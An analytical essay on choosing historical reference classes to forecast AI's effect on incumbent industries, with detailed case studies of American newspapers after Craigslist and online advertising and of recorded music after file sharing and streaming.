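# Choosing historical reference classes for predicting AI's effect on incumbent industries

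## Base rates, reference classes and what counts as survival

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar past cases as the first estimate for a new one. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which a given outcome happened is the base rate. People who ask what AI will do to established companies frequently use this method, often without naming it, because the internet and the digital camera also threatened such companies and the results are known.

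Different reference classes give different results. In early February 2026, shares in software companies fell steeply as investors came to think that AI could replace these companies' products. JPMorgan analysts called it the sector's deepest sell-off outside a recession in 30 years, according to Axios' *Is software dead?* (2026). Historical comparisons followed within days. In *Death of Software. Nah*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sinofsky (2026) compared software companies to the shops that many expected Amazon to destroy, pointed to Walmart's present size, and forecast more software than ever. A Goldman Sachs strategist compared them to newspapers, whose shares lost an average of 95% between 2002 and 2009, as Yahoo Finance's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors* reported. Deutsche Bank compared the sell-off to the bursting of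 the dot-com bubble, according to Pringle's *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?* (2026). Barclays compared it to the rise of Amazon's cloud computing business ten years earlier, after which no software giant went bankrupt, according to Wallstreetcn's *The last time the argument of "software is doomed" occurred* (2026).

The forecasters each picked an earlier episode, looked up how it ended and predicted the same outcome for software. Those who chose shops predict growth with some business failures, while those who chose newspapers predict a near-total loss for shareholders. The forecasts differ because of the episodes chosen, not because of errors in arithmetic.

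### The inside view and the outside view

The main argument for forecasting from past cases is that people forecast badly without them. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He ranked the present team slightly below average, though minutes earlier his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's.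 The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the ministry never used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written, the plan for the others and the obstacles in sight. One taking the outside view starts from the outcomes of similar past cases. These give what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the prediction you would make if you knew only the case's category. The forecaster then uses the details of the case to adjust it. In Fox's case the adjustment was small and made the forecast worse for the team.

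The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman admits. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman thinks the close match between the forecast and the eight years was a fluke. Experiments give firmer support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes one in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first had to state their own and their peers' entrance scores, which they already knew. Their average rating was 20% lower, though still overconfident.

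Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster first identifies a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison. The forecaster then uses credible data to find the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport in 2004, using 172 completed road projects. In 40% of them the final cost exceeded the estimate by no more than 10%, and in 80% by no more than 32%. So a planner who estimates that a new road will cost £100 million should budget £132 million to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending, or £115 million to accept an even chance. Planners may budget less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of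 the earlier roads did.

Construction suits the method unusually well because cost overrun means the same thing on every project and there are many projects to compare. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reviewed 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that nine in ten ran over budget. Roads overran by an average of 20.4%, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and railways by 44.7%, differences large enough that each type needs its own class. Cost estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. This stability helps forecasters, because a past frequency is a guide to the future only while its causes persist.

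Even in transport planning, the choice of reference class can change the estimate a good deal. The British scheme for adjusting cost estimates treats a guided bus on wheels as a road project and a guided bus on tracks as a rail project. To keep the risk of overspending to one in five, planners add 32% to the estimate for a road project and 57% for a rail project. A £100 million estimate for a busway therefore rises to £132 million or £157 million, depending on how planners classify it.

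Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Both limits matter for industries facing AI. There are few well-documented cases of a technology upending an industry, and industries such as newspapers and camera film differ from each other far more than motorway projects do.

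Some people conclude that no outside view is available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, two early writers on the future of AI, argued about this in a mailing list discussion of when AI would arrive (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005). Yudkowsky held that the outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same process. He thought that analogies fall short of this and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition, and he suggested using the class of past events that someone had predicted and called unprecedented.

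Some evidence supports Hanson. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that project managers who see their project as unique perform significantly worse than other managers, partly because they think they have little to learn from other projects. But most of those projects were not unique, so the finding doesn't settle whether AI is. Yudkowsky's remark about choosing the analogy last is also hard to dismiss. Flyvbjerg expects little from his method when forecasters gain by being wrong, as cities do when they compete for rail money. The same problem may affect the 2026 comparisons of software with shops or newspapers, since the people who made them mostly worked for firms that invest in companies or advise those who do.

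### The reference class problem

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasting agents, includes the instruction to establish the base rate for "the relevant reference class" before turning to specifics. The singular "class" obscures a problem that Hans Reichenbach described in 1949: a single event belongs to many classes, and these give it different probabilities.

Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), divides the problem into a metaphysical one and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is whether an event has one true probability. Hájek dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional. For example, John Smith has one chance of living to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and another given only that he is a 50-year-old Englishman. Neither is his one true chance. Similarly, a software company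 may have one chance of survival given that its customers are locked into long contracts, and another given that a rival can copy its product cheaply, and both figures may be right. The epistemological problem is which conditional probability to act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. Anyone who has to invest, lend or plan still has to choose one.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain why more data alone does not remove the need to choose a reference class. To estimate the chance that a woman named Alice dies within a year, an insurer would like data on people exactly like her, but there are none. The insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose them, each with its own death rate.

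The size of the class also affects how precise the base rate is. If two out of five closely similar industries collapsed, the base rate is 40%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, which rules out very little. If 200 of 500 loosely similar companies collapsed, the base rate is again 40%, and the interval shrinks to roughly 36% to 44%. However, this narrower interval doesn't show whether the new case resembles those 500 companies. Broadening the class therefore gives a more precise estimate, but one that is less relevant to the new case.

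Roth and Tolbert also retell a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the audience, only ten paid. The audience includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as a member of the audience, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. The example is meant to show that the evidence points three ways, but the counts are enough to work out the answer. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, yet only ten people paid, so Alfred must be one of the payers and have been counted twice. He did not sneak in, and none of the three base rates gives the right answer. Knowing where the classes overlap was more useful here than any rule for choosing between them. Such neat information is seldom available for industries, but it is still worth looking at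 what happened to firms that shared several features with the one in question, rather than just the most striking one.

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that none of this is really a problem, because a probability is always the output of a prediction method and never a property of the event. The method reduces a situation to a few features and turns those into a number. Such numbers are useful when they are calibrated. Predictions p₁ to p_d are calibrated on a set of d events if their sum equals the number of those events that happen, so if 100 events each have a prediction of 0.6, 60 of them occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so forecasters should decide which sets they care about and use a method that can be expected to be calibrated on those. For example, someone who decides every morning whether to take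 an umbrella needs forecasts that are calibrated over the year, and doesn't need to know the true chance of rain on any particular day.

This seems to me a fair answer for insurers and weather services. Roth and Tolbert reach a similar one: when two models disagree about many people, the cases on which they disagree can be used to show that at least one model is wrong and to help correct it. Both arguments depend on having many cases, though. Höltgen gives a formula that limits how often a bad method will look accurate on a sample of past predictions. If a method's predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average, the share of samples in which it appears to be off by less than 5 points is at most exp(−d × 0.15² / 2), where d is the number of predictions in the sample. That limit is about 10% for 200 predictions and 0.4% for 500. For ten predictions, a generous number for industries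 hit by a new technology, it is 89%, which rules out very little. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for with only a few high-stakes decisions, but he writes that a good record still gives some reason, however small, to trust the next prediction.

Choosing a reference class for AI's effect on incumbent industries therefore remains a problem. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, Kahneman told Walker that the class had been obvious in the curriculum case, but that usually there is no single answer. He advised looking at several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they do not, "you need to do some more thinking". Rules exist for combining them, but they need inputs that measure the same thing. Kahneman also thought that people had no business forecasting complex questions at all in times of very fast change.

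### Outcomes, units and time spans

Part of the disagreement of February 2026 came from measuring different outcomes, not from the choice of class. The newspaper figure was for share prices, while the Barclays figure was for bankruptcies. An industry's shares can lose 95% of their value without a single bankruptcy, so both figures could be true of the same companies.

An example with an invented firm and invented dates shows the differences. Marlow publishes printed road atlases and has 30% of the market in 2000, when satellite navigation for cars goes on general sale. Its revenue keeps growing until it peaks at $1 billion in 2006, then falls. In 2013 Marlow can no longer pay its debts, and a court cancels the old shares and hands the company to its lenders. By 2018 revenue is down to $260 million, which is $200 million in 2006 dollars after a 30% rise in prices. Sales then hold steady. Marlow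 still publishes atlases under its old name, with 900 employees, down from 5,000.

| Measure | Definition | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | A firm that held a substantial share of its market before the new technology arrived | Yes, with 30% |
| Survival | The firm still operates, under continuous ownership or through a traceable successor | Yes |
| Revenue loss | Fall in inflation-adjusted revenue from peak to trough | 80% |
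| Restructuring | Bankruptcy reorganisation, merger, break-up, large layoffs or a move into another business | Yes, in 2013 |
| Lag | Time between the technology's commercial arrival and the peak of incumbents' revenue | 6 years |
| Shareholder return | Change in the value of the original shares | −100% |

If ten firms each went bankrupt and survived, like Marlow, their survival rate and bankruptcy rate would both be 100%, so an optimist and a pessimist could each cite an accurate figure to support their view.

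A real company can also keep operating while its investors lose most of their money. Eurotunnel, the operator of the tunnel under the English Channel, sold shares to the public in 1987. The share price more than tripled, then fell by two thirds twice, to about a ninth of its peak. In 1995 the company stopped paying interest on its loans, and it did not recover from the restructuring until 2007 (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*). Its trouble came from a bad forecast of costs and revenue, not from displacement by a new technology. Because the trains kept running, a table of survivors would include Eurotunnel with no sign of this trouble.

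What counts as survival is partly a convention, and mergers are the hardest cases to classify. Sinofsky lists EMC, Sun and Lotus among the computer companies that did not survive the age of the PC and the internet. Dell bought EMC, Oracle bought Sun and IBM bought Lotus, so under the table's definition all three survived through a successor and went through restructuring. Neither way of counting is wrong, but base rates that use different definitions cannot be averaged together.

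The list of firms used to calculate a survival rate has to include those that were incumbents when the technology arrived, even if nobody remembers them now. Walmart, for example, is easy to remember because it withstood competition from Amazon. Drawing the list from today's well-known companies selects on the outcome and pushes the survival rate towards 100%, whatever the true rate was.

Whether an industry survived also depends on the unit being measured. Marlow survived as a firm, but its main product nearly vanished and 82% of its jobs were lost. Total spending on maps and navigation may well have grown, with the money going to companies that did not exist in 2000. A forecast that "the map industry will be fine" could therefore come true even if every firm that sold maps in 2000 went bankrupt. Sinofsky's forecast of more software than ever is about a product, and leaves open which companies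 will sell it and at what profit.

The choice of time span can change whether a firm counts as a survivor. Five years after satellite navigation arrived, Marlow's revenue was still rising, so a study with a five-year window would have recorded no harm. The harm took six years to appear, and with a 15-year window the same firm counts as a bankruptcy. Sinofsky writes that over a period longer than a career every company or its products will have changed completely, but that this will not broadly happen "on any investing timeline". Investing timelines vary, however, and a pension fund's is much longer than a day trader's. A usable base rate has to specify the firms, the outcome and the time span, for instance as the share of firms with at least a tenth of their market at the technology's arrival that had gone through bankruptcy within 15 years.

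## American newspapers after online advertising

The best-known number from this case is the 95% fall in newspaper shares that the Goldman Sachs strategist cited to software investors, but the number of papers, their revenue and their jobs fell by quite different amounts. Before the web, a newspaper sold one printed bundle to three groups of customers. Readers paid for the news. Shops and brands bought display advertisements, which ran beside the articles. Private sellers, landlords and employers bought classified advertisements, short notices for used cars, flats and jobs that usually had their own section.

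American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising in 2000 and only $11 billion from readers, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classifieds made up 40% of the advertising revenue, about $20 billion, or a third of the combined total. Publishers kept the price of the paper low because every extra reader made the advertising space more valuable.

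The classified section was the easiest part of a newspaper to copy online. Craig Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995 as an email list for friends and turned it into a website a year later. It carried no news or display advertising, and almost every notice was free. Job sites such as Monster and auction sites such as eBay competed for the same advertisers.

### Revenue and the lag

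Newspapers' advertising revenue fell 47%, from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010. Consumer prices rose by about 27% in those ten years, so the 2010 figure is worth about $20.5 billion in 2000 dollars, a real loss of 58%. If circulation revenue stayed at $11 billion a year, advertising and circulation revenue together fell by about 51% in real terms.

Advertising revenue kept falling after 2010, so its total decline from peak to trough is larger than 58%. Analysts expect newspapers' total revenue to fall by about another 5% in 2026, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of journalism. Print advertising is still shrinking, and growth in digital income has slowed.

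The lag was about five years, counting from Craigslist's start in 1995 and taking 2000 as the peak. Much of that delay was the time Craigslist took to reach most newspapers' markets. It served only the San Francisco area until 2000, and had sites for 115 places in 2005 and 331 in 2008. Djourelova and colleagues followed daily papers to 2010, and 45% of those papers never had a Craigslist site in their home county in that period. Where a site opened, the local paper's staff began to shrink within a few years. A technology that reaches every market at once could affect incumbents after a much shorter lag.

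### How the loss of classifieds reached display advertising

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, give a simple model of a newspaper with three groups of customers. Suppose a town has 100 potential readers, and the most that each would pay for a copy is spread evenly between nothing and $1. At a price of p dollars, 100 × (1 − p) of them buy the paper. Each potential advertiser gains between nothing and $1 from every reader who sees the advertisement, again spread evenly. The sizes of the two groups of advertisers are m for classifieds and n for display, and the model ignores printing costs. The publisher then earns the most by setting the price at

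p = (4 − m − n) / 8

The more potential advertisers there are, the cheaper the paper should be. The best advertising fee, in dollars, is half the number of copies sold, and half the advertisers in each group accept it. With m = 1.2 and n = 1.6, the revenue mix is close to the actual mix in 2000. The table shows what happens if every classified advertiser then leaves for a free website, so that m falls to zero.

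| | Before | Classifieds gone, same price | Classifieds gone, best new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a copy | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Copies sold | 85 | 85 | 70 |
| Classified revenue | $25.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Display revenue | $34.00 | $34.00 | $28.00 |
| Revenue from readers | $12.75 | $12.75 | $21.00 |
| Total | $72.25 | $46.75 | $49.00 |

In the model, the publisher does best by doubling the price, because each reader now attracts less advertising money. Fifteen readers give up the paper, and display revenue falls by 18% even though the website sells no display advertising. The publisher accepts this loss in order to collect more from readers. Total revenue falls by 32%, compared with 35% if the price stays the same, and the total loss is slightly smaller than the lost classified revenue.

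Real newspapers may do worse than in the model, which holds the paper's quality constant. A publisher that loses a third of its revenue will probably cut staff, and a thinner paper gives readers a second reason to leave.

### What happened where Craigslist arrived

The national figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to Craigslist, because broadband, search engines and the 2008 recession affected newspapers in the same years. But Craigslist opened in different towns at different times, so both research teams compared how papers changed after a local site opened with how papers elsewhere changed over the same years. They also compared papers that relied heavily on classifieds with papers that did not, judging reliance by whether a paper had a manager or editor for classified advertising. Papers with such a manager gave classifieds about 35% more pages than similar papers without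 one.

The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had picked towns where the newspaper was already failing. Djourelova and colleagues checked this for counties with a daily paper. Population and the number of internet providers explained 37% of the variation in when Craigslist arrived. After they controlled for both, the arrival date had no relation to the local paper's circulation, its staff or whether it had a classified-ads manager. Before Craigslist arrived, the papers that would later face it also had the same staffing trend as the others.

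Seamans and Zhu looked mainly at prices. In their 2010 draft, papers that relied on classifieds cut their classified rates by close to 20% more than other papers did after Craigslist arrived, although the estimate is imprecise. NYU Stern, Seamans's business school, lists the final estimates for the other changes: subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display advertising rates fell by 3.1%. The model predicts the direction of all these changes.

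Djourelova and colleagues looked at staff and content, using yearbooks that cover more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010. Their main equation, in simplified form, is

staff = β × after + γ × (after × reliant) + paper effect + year effect + controls

"After" is 1 once Craigslist has opened in the paper's county and 0 before, and "reliant" is 1 for a paper that had a classified manager in 2000. The paper effect removes lasting differences between papers, and the year effect removes changes shared by all papers in a given year. β measures the change at papers without a classified manager, and γ measures how much more the reliant papers changed.

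On average, papers lost 1.2 of the jobs listed in the yearbooks, or 6%, after Craigslist arrived. The whole effect came from the reliant papers, which lost about three more jobs than the others, or 14% of the average staff. The yearbooks list only about 21 jobs per paper, mostly managers and editors, so these percentages do not describe the whole payroll. Reliant papers cut advertising managers the most, by 23%, and cut news executives and editors by about 9%. They employed fewer politics editors, but the number of sports and entertainment editors did not change detectably. Articles that mentioned local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30%.

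Circulation per head at the reliant papers fell by about 4%, close to the other team's estimate, so the fall seems well established. Its cause is less certain. Seamans and Zhu point to higher subscription prices, but Djourelova and colleagues found no significant price rise. In their survey data, the readers who left were those likely to care about the news pages, and an interest in classifieds made no difference. That fits a decline in the paper's quality better than the loss of the advertisements themselves.

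These studies isolate the effect of losing one part of the bundle, which the national decline alone does not show. They do not measure the full effect of online advertising on newspapers, because the comparison papers were also losing classifieds to Monster and eBay, and the year effect removes losses that all papers shared. The 14% is therefore not the internet's total effect on newspaper staff, and subtracting it from the national fall in jobs would not show how much of the fall had other causes.

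The best-known estimate from this research has a similar limit. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014) estimates that buyers of classified ads saved $5.0 billion, in 2000 dollars, between 2000 and 2007. That is about $0.6 billion a year, or 3% of newspapers' classified revenue in 2000. Newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010. The savings must have been higher towards 2007, when Craigslist covered far more towns, but they still explain only a small part of the national loss.

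Craigslist received very little of the saved money. Seamans and Zhu quote an outside estimate that its advertising revenue in 2009 was about $150 million. The same source thought it could have earned at least $1 billion. Advertisers kept the difference. Tracing an industry's lost revenue to its new rivals will miss such savings, because they are no longer any company's revenue.

### Closures and jobs

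Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that Craigslist reduced the number of daily papers in a county. But their data stop in 2010, only a few years after most of the local sites opened, and most of the papers that have disappeared since 2005 were not dailies.

The longer record comes from Medill's annual *State of Local News Report* (Metzger, 2025). It lists 8,891 local papers for 2005 (1,566 dailies and 7,325 non-dailies, mostly weeklies) and 5,419 for 2025 (937 dailies and 4,482 non-dailies). The total fell by nearly 3,500 papers, or 39%, with dailies and non-dailies declining at almost the same rate. The count excludes advertising sheets, monthlies and specialist titles such as business journals (Local News Initiative).

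Other accounts of the 2025 edition compare the 7,325 papers of 2005 with either 4,490 or 5,428 in 2025. The 4,490 figure appears to be a slightly different count of non-dailies, and the 5,428 figure a slightly different total. Comparing 7,325 with 5,428 understates the loss, at 26%, because only the 2025 figure includes dailies.

The 2026 edition counts 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026 and about 5,400 remaining papers. That is a closure rate of 2.7% a year, close to the average net loss of 2.4% a year since 2005, although the Local News Initiative describes it as a surge.

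Some of these closures had other causes besides the internet. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18% in the past year, and some owners retired without finding a buyer. The Aurelia Star in Iowa shut in 2025 after county officials voted to stop publishing public notices in it.

Not every lost title counts as a failure under the first section's definition of survival, because some have a traceable successor. Gannett, the largest newspaper chain, merged most of its suburban papers near Boston into a single website. New Jersey's Star-Ledger stopped printing in February 2025 but continued online, so Metzger reclassified it as a digital outlet.

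Some papers that count as survivors have shrunk a great deal. The Southern Illinoisan still publishes, but it has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. More than 80% of American dailies now print fewer than seven days a week, and total print circulation has fallen from about 120 million to 38 million since 2005.

Jobs fell much further than the number of papers. Newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2024, a loss of 75%, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Metzger. Newsroom jobs fell by 60%, from 75,000 to about 30,000, while all other newspaper jobs, such as printing, delivery and selling advertisements, fell by 79%. The decline is continuing, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), and three large chains made severe cuts in late summer 2026.

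Digital publishers have not made up for these losses. They lost more than 1,800 journalists between 2023 and 2024, more than newspapers did. Newspaper websites are also losing readers. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports a 50% fall in their traffic. Metzger partly links the earlier decline to AI summaries in search results, so the latest newspaper figures no longer reflect only the effects of the older internet.

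### Chains, bankruptcies and digital subscriptions

The number of newspaper owners fell from 3,995 in 2005 to just under 1,900 in 2025, a faster decline than in the number of papers. Among dailies, the number of owners fell from 459 to 162. Ten companies now control 60% of the dailies.

Most of the large chains of 2005 still exist in some form. McClatchy bought Knight Ridder in 2006. The parent company of GateHouse bought Gannett in 2019 and took its name, combining the two largest chains of 2005. MediaNews Group, owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, absorbed two more large owners.

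Several chains also went through bankruptcy, including Tribune in 2008, GateHouse in 2013 and McClatchy in 2020. They kept publishing while the courts dealt with their debts, so each counts as both a survivor and a restructuring. Small owners are more likely to close their papers outright. Half the 136 closures first reported for the 2025 edition were at independent chains with five papers or fewer, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025).

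A few newspapers replaced much of their lost advertising with digital subscriptions. The *New York Times*, which began charging online readers in 2011, now has more than ten million subscribers. But it sells to readers across the country and abroad, which a small-city newspaper cannot easily do, and fewer than one in five Americans pay for news. Djourelova and colleagues left the *Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* out of their sample. NYU Stern's *Prof. Robert Seamans's research on Craigslist's impact on newspapers* (2013) notes that Seamans and Zhu did the same.

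Medill also publishes a yearly list of local outlets that are doing well, some of which charge online readers. The list is a poor guide to the chance of success because Medill chooses the outlets for their success, and only about four of the twelve on the 2025 list are long-established newspapers. One of those four is the Daily Herald in the Chicago suburbs, whose publisher, Paddock Publications, closed more than a dozen other Illinois papers in June 2026. Metzger's data on web traffic at 100 of the largest papers is a better guide. Over the four years he tracked, traffic grew at only 11 of them.

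### Different base rates for different outcomes

The available figures cover different periods, so the last column of the table converts each fall into an average yearly rate.

| Measure | Start | End | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local papers | 8,891 (2005) | 5,419 (2025) | 39% | 2.4% |
| Newspaper owners | 3,995 (2005) | about 1,900 (2025) | 52% | 3.6% |
| Print circulation | 120 million (2005) | 38 million (2025) | 68% | 5.6% |
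| Newspaper jobs | 365,460 (2005) | 91,550 (2024) | 75% | 7.0% |
| Advertising revenue, in 2000 dollars | $49 billion (2000) | $20.5 billion (2010) | 58% | 8.3% |

Advertising revenue shrank more than three times as fast as the number of papers. Jobs shrank nearly three times as fast, leaving one in 2024 for every four in 2005. Publishers kept most titles going by printing less often, merging newsrooms and employing far fewer people. A lender in 2005 should have put a typical local paper's chance of surviving another 20 years at about 60%.

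## Recorded music after file sharing and streaming

By 2010, American newspapers had lost 58% of their advertising revenue over ten years, after inflation, and the world's record companies had lost 53% of their revenue over eleven years. The two industries looked like cases of the same kind at the time, but newspapers have kept shrinking since then, while recorded music has grown every year since 2015.

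### From the CD to the subscription

In 1999 record companies earned most of their money from CDs. An album had about a dozen songs, and a listener who wanted one often had to buy them all. That June, a student named Shawn Fanning released Napster, a program that let people copy songs from each other's computers without paying. The record companies sued, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001 to comply with a court order. Programs that had no central server to shut down took its place.

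The *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, puts world recorded music revenue at $22.3 billion in 1999, the first year in its series. Revenue was still $22.1 billion in 2001, then fell almost without a break. Apple began selling single songs for 99 cents in its iTunes store in April 2003. Download revenue reached $4.2 billion in 2012, but annual sales of CDs and other physical formats had fallen by $11.8 billion since 2003, almost three times as much.

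Total revenue reached its low of $13.1 billion in 2014. By then services such as Spotify, which opened in 2008, were charging a monthly fee for access to millions of songs. Revenue from streaming, including free services that carry advertisements, grew from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $22 billion in 2025. Total revenue rose 6.4% in 2025 to $31.7 billion, the eleventh year of growth in a row. Streaming brought in 69.6% of that revenue, and 837 million people used paid subscriptions. Record companies received about $20 a year for each of these users.

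| Year | Turning point | Revenue ($bn) | In 2025 dollars ($bn) | Real change since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Napster appears | 22.3 | 43.1 | |
| 2004 | First full year of the iTunes store | 19.2 | 32.7 | −24% |
| 2010 | CD sales down by more than 60% | 13.8 | 20.4 | −53% |
| 2014 | Lowest revenue | 13.1 | 17.8 | −59% |
| 2020 | Streaming earns over 60% of revenue | 20.0 | 24.9 | −42% |
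| 2025 | Eleventh year of growth | 31.7 | 31.7 | −26% |

Inflation-adjusted revenue peaked in 1999, the year Napster arrived, so the lag between its arrival and the peak was less than a year. For newspapers, the lag was about five years. Craigslist spread from town to town, whereas anyone with an internet connection could install Napster.

IFPI's revenue figures for the same year differ between reports because each edition converts the whole series at the latest year's exchange rates (IFPI, *Methodology & Sources*, 2026). *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion, According to IFPI Report* (Nicholson, 2015) gave about $26.6 billion for 1999 and $14.97 billion for 2014. Comparing that 1999 figure with the new figure for 2025 gives growth of 19%, while the current series gives 42%.

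A worse error is to mix what shoppers paid with what record companies received. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite piracy, digital music sales catch up to CDs* (2015) compared sales of $40 billion in 1999 with $14.97 billion in 2014, a fall of 63%. The 1999 figure is probably retail, while the 2014 figure is wholesale. Nicholson's two figures give a fall of 44%.

### Revenue after inflation

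IFPI calls the 2025 figure an all-time high. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* (2026) reported it as the first above $30 billion, without mentioning inflation. *Global Recorded Music Revenues Top $30 Billion For the First Time Since* (2026), on the music blog That Eric Alper, notes that the figure isn't adjusted for inflation but doesn't calculate how much difference the adjustment would make.

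Adjusting for inflation reverses the result. US consumer prices rose 93% between 1999 and 2025, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), so record companies' 1999 revenue of $22.3 billion is worth $43.1 billion in 2025 dollars. Their 2025 revenue was 26% below that. If it kept growing at the 2025 rate, about 3.7% after inflation, it would return to its 1999 level in about 2034.

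US inflation is only a rough guide to a worldwide total, since prices in Japan, the second-largest market, rose much more slowly. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because 2025 would be a record in real terms only if prices had risen by less than 42% in 26 years, or about 1.4% a year.

The real gap may be larger, because the 1999 figure covers only physical sales. The 2025 figure also includes $2.9 billion from broadcasters and public venues that play recordings, and $0.6 billion from films, advertisements and games that use them. Without these two items, 2025 revenue is 35% below the 1999 level.

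Growth also differs by region. According to Music Business Worldwide, revenue rose 17.1% in Latin America in 2025 but only 3.5% in the United States and Canada, less than one percentage point above US inflation.

### How much of the fall did file sharing cause?

If free copying caused the fall, music belongs in a reference class with products that customers can suddenly get without paying. If the sale of single songs caused it, music is closer to newspapers, which lost one part of a profitable bundle.

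Measuring the effect is hard because people both buy and download popular albums. A simple comparison would find that heavily downloaded albums sell well, even if every download cost a sale. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, tried to get around this with school holidays abroad. When German teenagers were at home, they would share more files, and Americans would find more songs to copy. German holidays should have no other effect on which albums Americans buy. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

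downloads = a + b × (German pupils on holiday) + other factors

sales = c + d × (downloads predicted by the first step) + other factors

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf matched downloads from file-sharing servers in the last four months of 2002 to the US sales of many albums, and found that the effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the least favourable estimate in an early draft, 5,000 downloaded songs reduced sales by one CD, according to Harvard Magazine's *Upside for Downloads*. An effect that small could explain very little of the 15% fall in US CD shipments in the two years to 2002.

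In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, the economist Stan Liebowitz argued that the first step produced an absurdly large estimate of b, which implied that American file sharing would drop to zero if all German secondary pupils were in school. If b is that far off, the predicted downloads are also wrong, and d is weak evidence about sales. Other researchers cannot check the original download data because Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf never released them.

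Liebowitz (2005) compared 99 American cities, using data on internet use, record sales and population to examine how sales changed between the years before and after file sharing began. He concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline in sales and had also prevented growth. Liebowitz (2008) estimated a loss larger than the actual decline, which is possible if sales would otherwise have risen. For example, if sales fell from 100 to 80 but would have reached 105 without file sharing, then file sharing reduced sales by 25, or 125% of the actual decline of 20.

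Liebowitz relied on internet use as a proxy for file sharing, which is the weak point of his study. People who go online may buy fewer records because they spend their time differently. He tested this possibility and found that the internet reduced television and radio use by 7 to 13%, too little to suggest that lost time explains the fall in record sales. The link between internet use and falling sales was also strongest in the genres most exposed to file sharing. These checks make his conclusion more credible, though they can't rule out every other difference between cities.

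Liebowitz (2014), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?*, converted other researchers' results into the percentage of the decline that file sharing caused. Most of the studies implied that file sharing could account for the whole decline up to about 2005. Fewer studies covered later years, and they suggested that the move to digital formats may also have contributed.

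The argument continued for a decade after the first paper. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) said their finding showed that piracy contributed to the decline but was not its main cause. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, "indistinguishable from zero", because its margin of error leaves room for a small effect. Liebowitz rejected their defence in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf’s Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*.

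For the years up to 2005, Liebowitz has the better case, because studies with different data and methods mostly agree with him. But he wrote the review that compares them, and his own work is part of the dispute. The evidence also covers only part of the fall in world revenue, about half of which came after 2005, in the years researchers have studied least. In 2025 dollars, revenue dropped by $12.3 billion between 1999 and 2005 and by another $13.0 billion between 2005 and 2014.

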